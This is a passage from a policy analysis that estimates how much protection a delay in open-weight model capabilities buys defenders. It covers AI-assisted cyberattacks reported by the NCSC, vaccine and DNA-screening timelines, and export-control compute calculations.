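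On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted, however, that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase as fast as the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that security companies were also tracking a rise.

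*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out an attack step by step. Security testers originally built such tools to check their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers.

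The timing fits the spread of better open-weight models, but the NCSC didn't separate their effect from the effects of the tools and the resellers. It also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI had made old weaknesses easier to exploit, so a forgotten password key that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

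A longer delay before GLM-5.3 would have prevented only some of these attacks, since weaker models can also find a forgotten key. Many victims had already had years to fix the problem.

### Can stronger models defend against weaker ones?

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies with the best models to use their lead for defence. Glasswing shows that this can work when a capable organisation controls its own software. In the long run this approach could favour defenders, because a developer can search new code for flaws before any attacker sees it.

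For now, attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, explained why in a blog post that Martin reported in September. An attacker's agent gets confirmation when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware sends back a signal, but a defender's agent often doesn't. Attackers can usually retry a failed attack, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each risky defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defence however good the model is.

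The British government hopes to reduce this disadvantage. Computer Weekly describes plans for a national system in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against them, without necessarily waiting for a person. Chismon thinks automated defence is not yet ready to rely on. He advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat information, and to keep improving their security in the usual ways.

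Defenders don't always need the leader's best model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, though a critic calls this overstated. If defenders rely on open models, delaying those models also delays some of the defence.

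### Slow defences in biology

A stronger model could help design a vaccine against a virus that a weaker model had helped someone make, but design may be only a small part of the time needed to get a vaccine to people. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, so even instant design would have saved only days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after trials. It took until late May 2021, more than 16 months after the sequence was published, for half of American adults to be fully vaccinated.

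Nobody can start making a vaccine for a new virus until it has been identified, but governments can use the buffer to pay for factories and trial networks that would shorten the wait for one. Toner also suggests investing in treatments and vaccines that work against many viruses, such as a universal flu vaccine. These could take many years to develop, and better AI may shorten the research more than the trials.

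Screening DNA orders can start sooner. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it denies the attacker a necessary material. The technology exists, but making everyone use it is slow. President Biden ordered federal screening rules in October 2023, and officials published them the following April. The requirement covered only federally funded buyers and was due to begin in April 2025, 18 months after Biden's order. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the rules.

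Governments can buy protective equipment such as masks well before an outbreak, without knowing anything about the virus, but they often fail to keep enough. The United States gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived more than ten years later. More time would not have helped much, because the obstacle was getting the government to spend the money, not the time needed to make masks.

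The three defences therefore need very different amounts of time. A six-month delay could be enough to enlarge a stockpile if factories have spare capacity. But the American attempt at screening had an 18-month timetable, and a vaccine can take more than a year to reach most people after a virus appears.

### A six-month lag and a two-year defence

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking capability today, an open-weight model matches it in six months, and a country's power and water companies need two years to secure their networks. Even if the companies start today, they will finish 18 months after the open-weight model gains the capability.

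The table uses the delay formula to show how much further the open-weight developer's compute would have to be cut to add those 18 months, and how long the wait would be after a tenfold cut. The calculations assume that the developer's compute doesn't otherwise grow.

| Yearly fall in the compute requirement | Cut needed to add 18 months | Total wait after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5-fold | 31 months |
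| 10× | 32-fold | 18 months |
| 60× | 465-fold | 13 months |

Export controls don't remove the chips a country already has, so a fivefold cut may be harder to achieve than it sounds. A 32-fold cut would leave China with about 63,000 of its roughly two million H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI estimates are in Huawei's Horinger data centre alone.

A control could more realistically stop the developer's compute from growing. If that compute would otherwise have grown 2.5× a year, stopping its growth completely would lengthen the wait from six months to about eleven when the compute required falls 3× a year, a little over eight when it falls 10×, and just over seven when it falls 60×. If the shortage also slowed research enough to reduce the yearly fall from 10× to 5×, the wait would be a year, which is still only half the time the companies need.

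Even this requires every developer who might publish such a model to face the same limit, and American developers don't. If an American open-weight model is as close to the frontier in hacking as Amazon's Ergo was in general ability, it will end the buffer after about six months, no matter how far Chinese developers have fallen behind.

Earlier warning could help more. If people foresaw the capability a year before it appeared, and the companies started then, they would be only six months short. Completely stopping the growth in the developer's compute would provide one to five of those months, depending on the rate. The companies could try to make up the rest by working faster or limiting the damage from a successful attack.

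A delay too short for every company to finish securing its network can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose the companies start work when the capability appears and finish at a steady rate over the two years. With a six-month wait, a quarter of them are ready when the model becomes public, and the average company is exposed for 6.8 months. Extending the wait to 8.4 months, as in the 10× case, cuts average exposure by a quarter, to 5.1 months. The gain is smaller if the most important companies are also the slowest, or if attackers seek out those still exposed.

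Some defences protect much less when they are only partly in place. If most DNA suppliers screen their orders but an attacker can easily find one that doesn't, a few more months help little unless the remaining suppliers start screening in that time. If the power companies wait for the first serious attack before they start work, a chip control delays the attack and the defence by the same amount.
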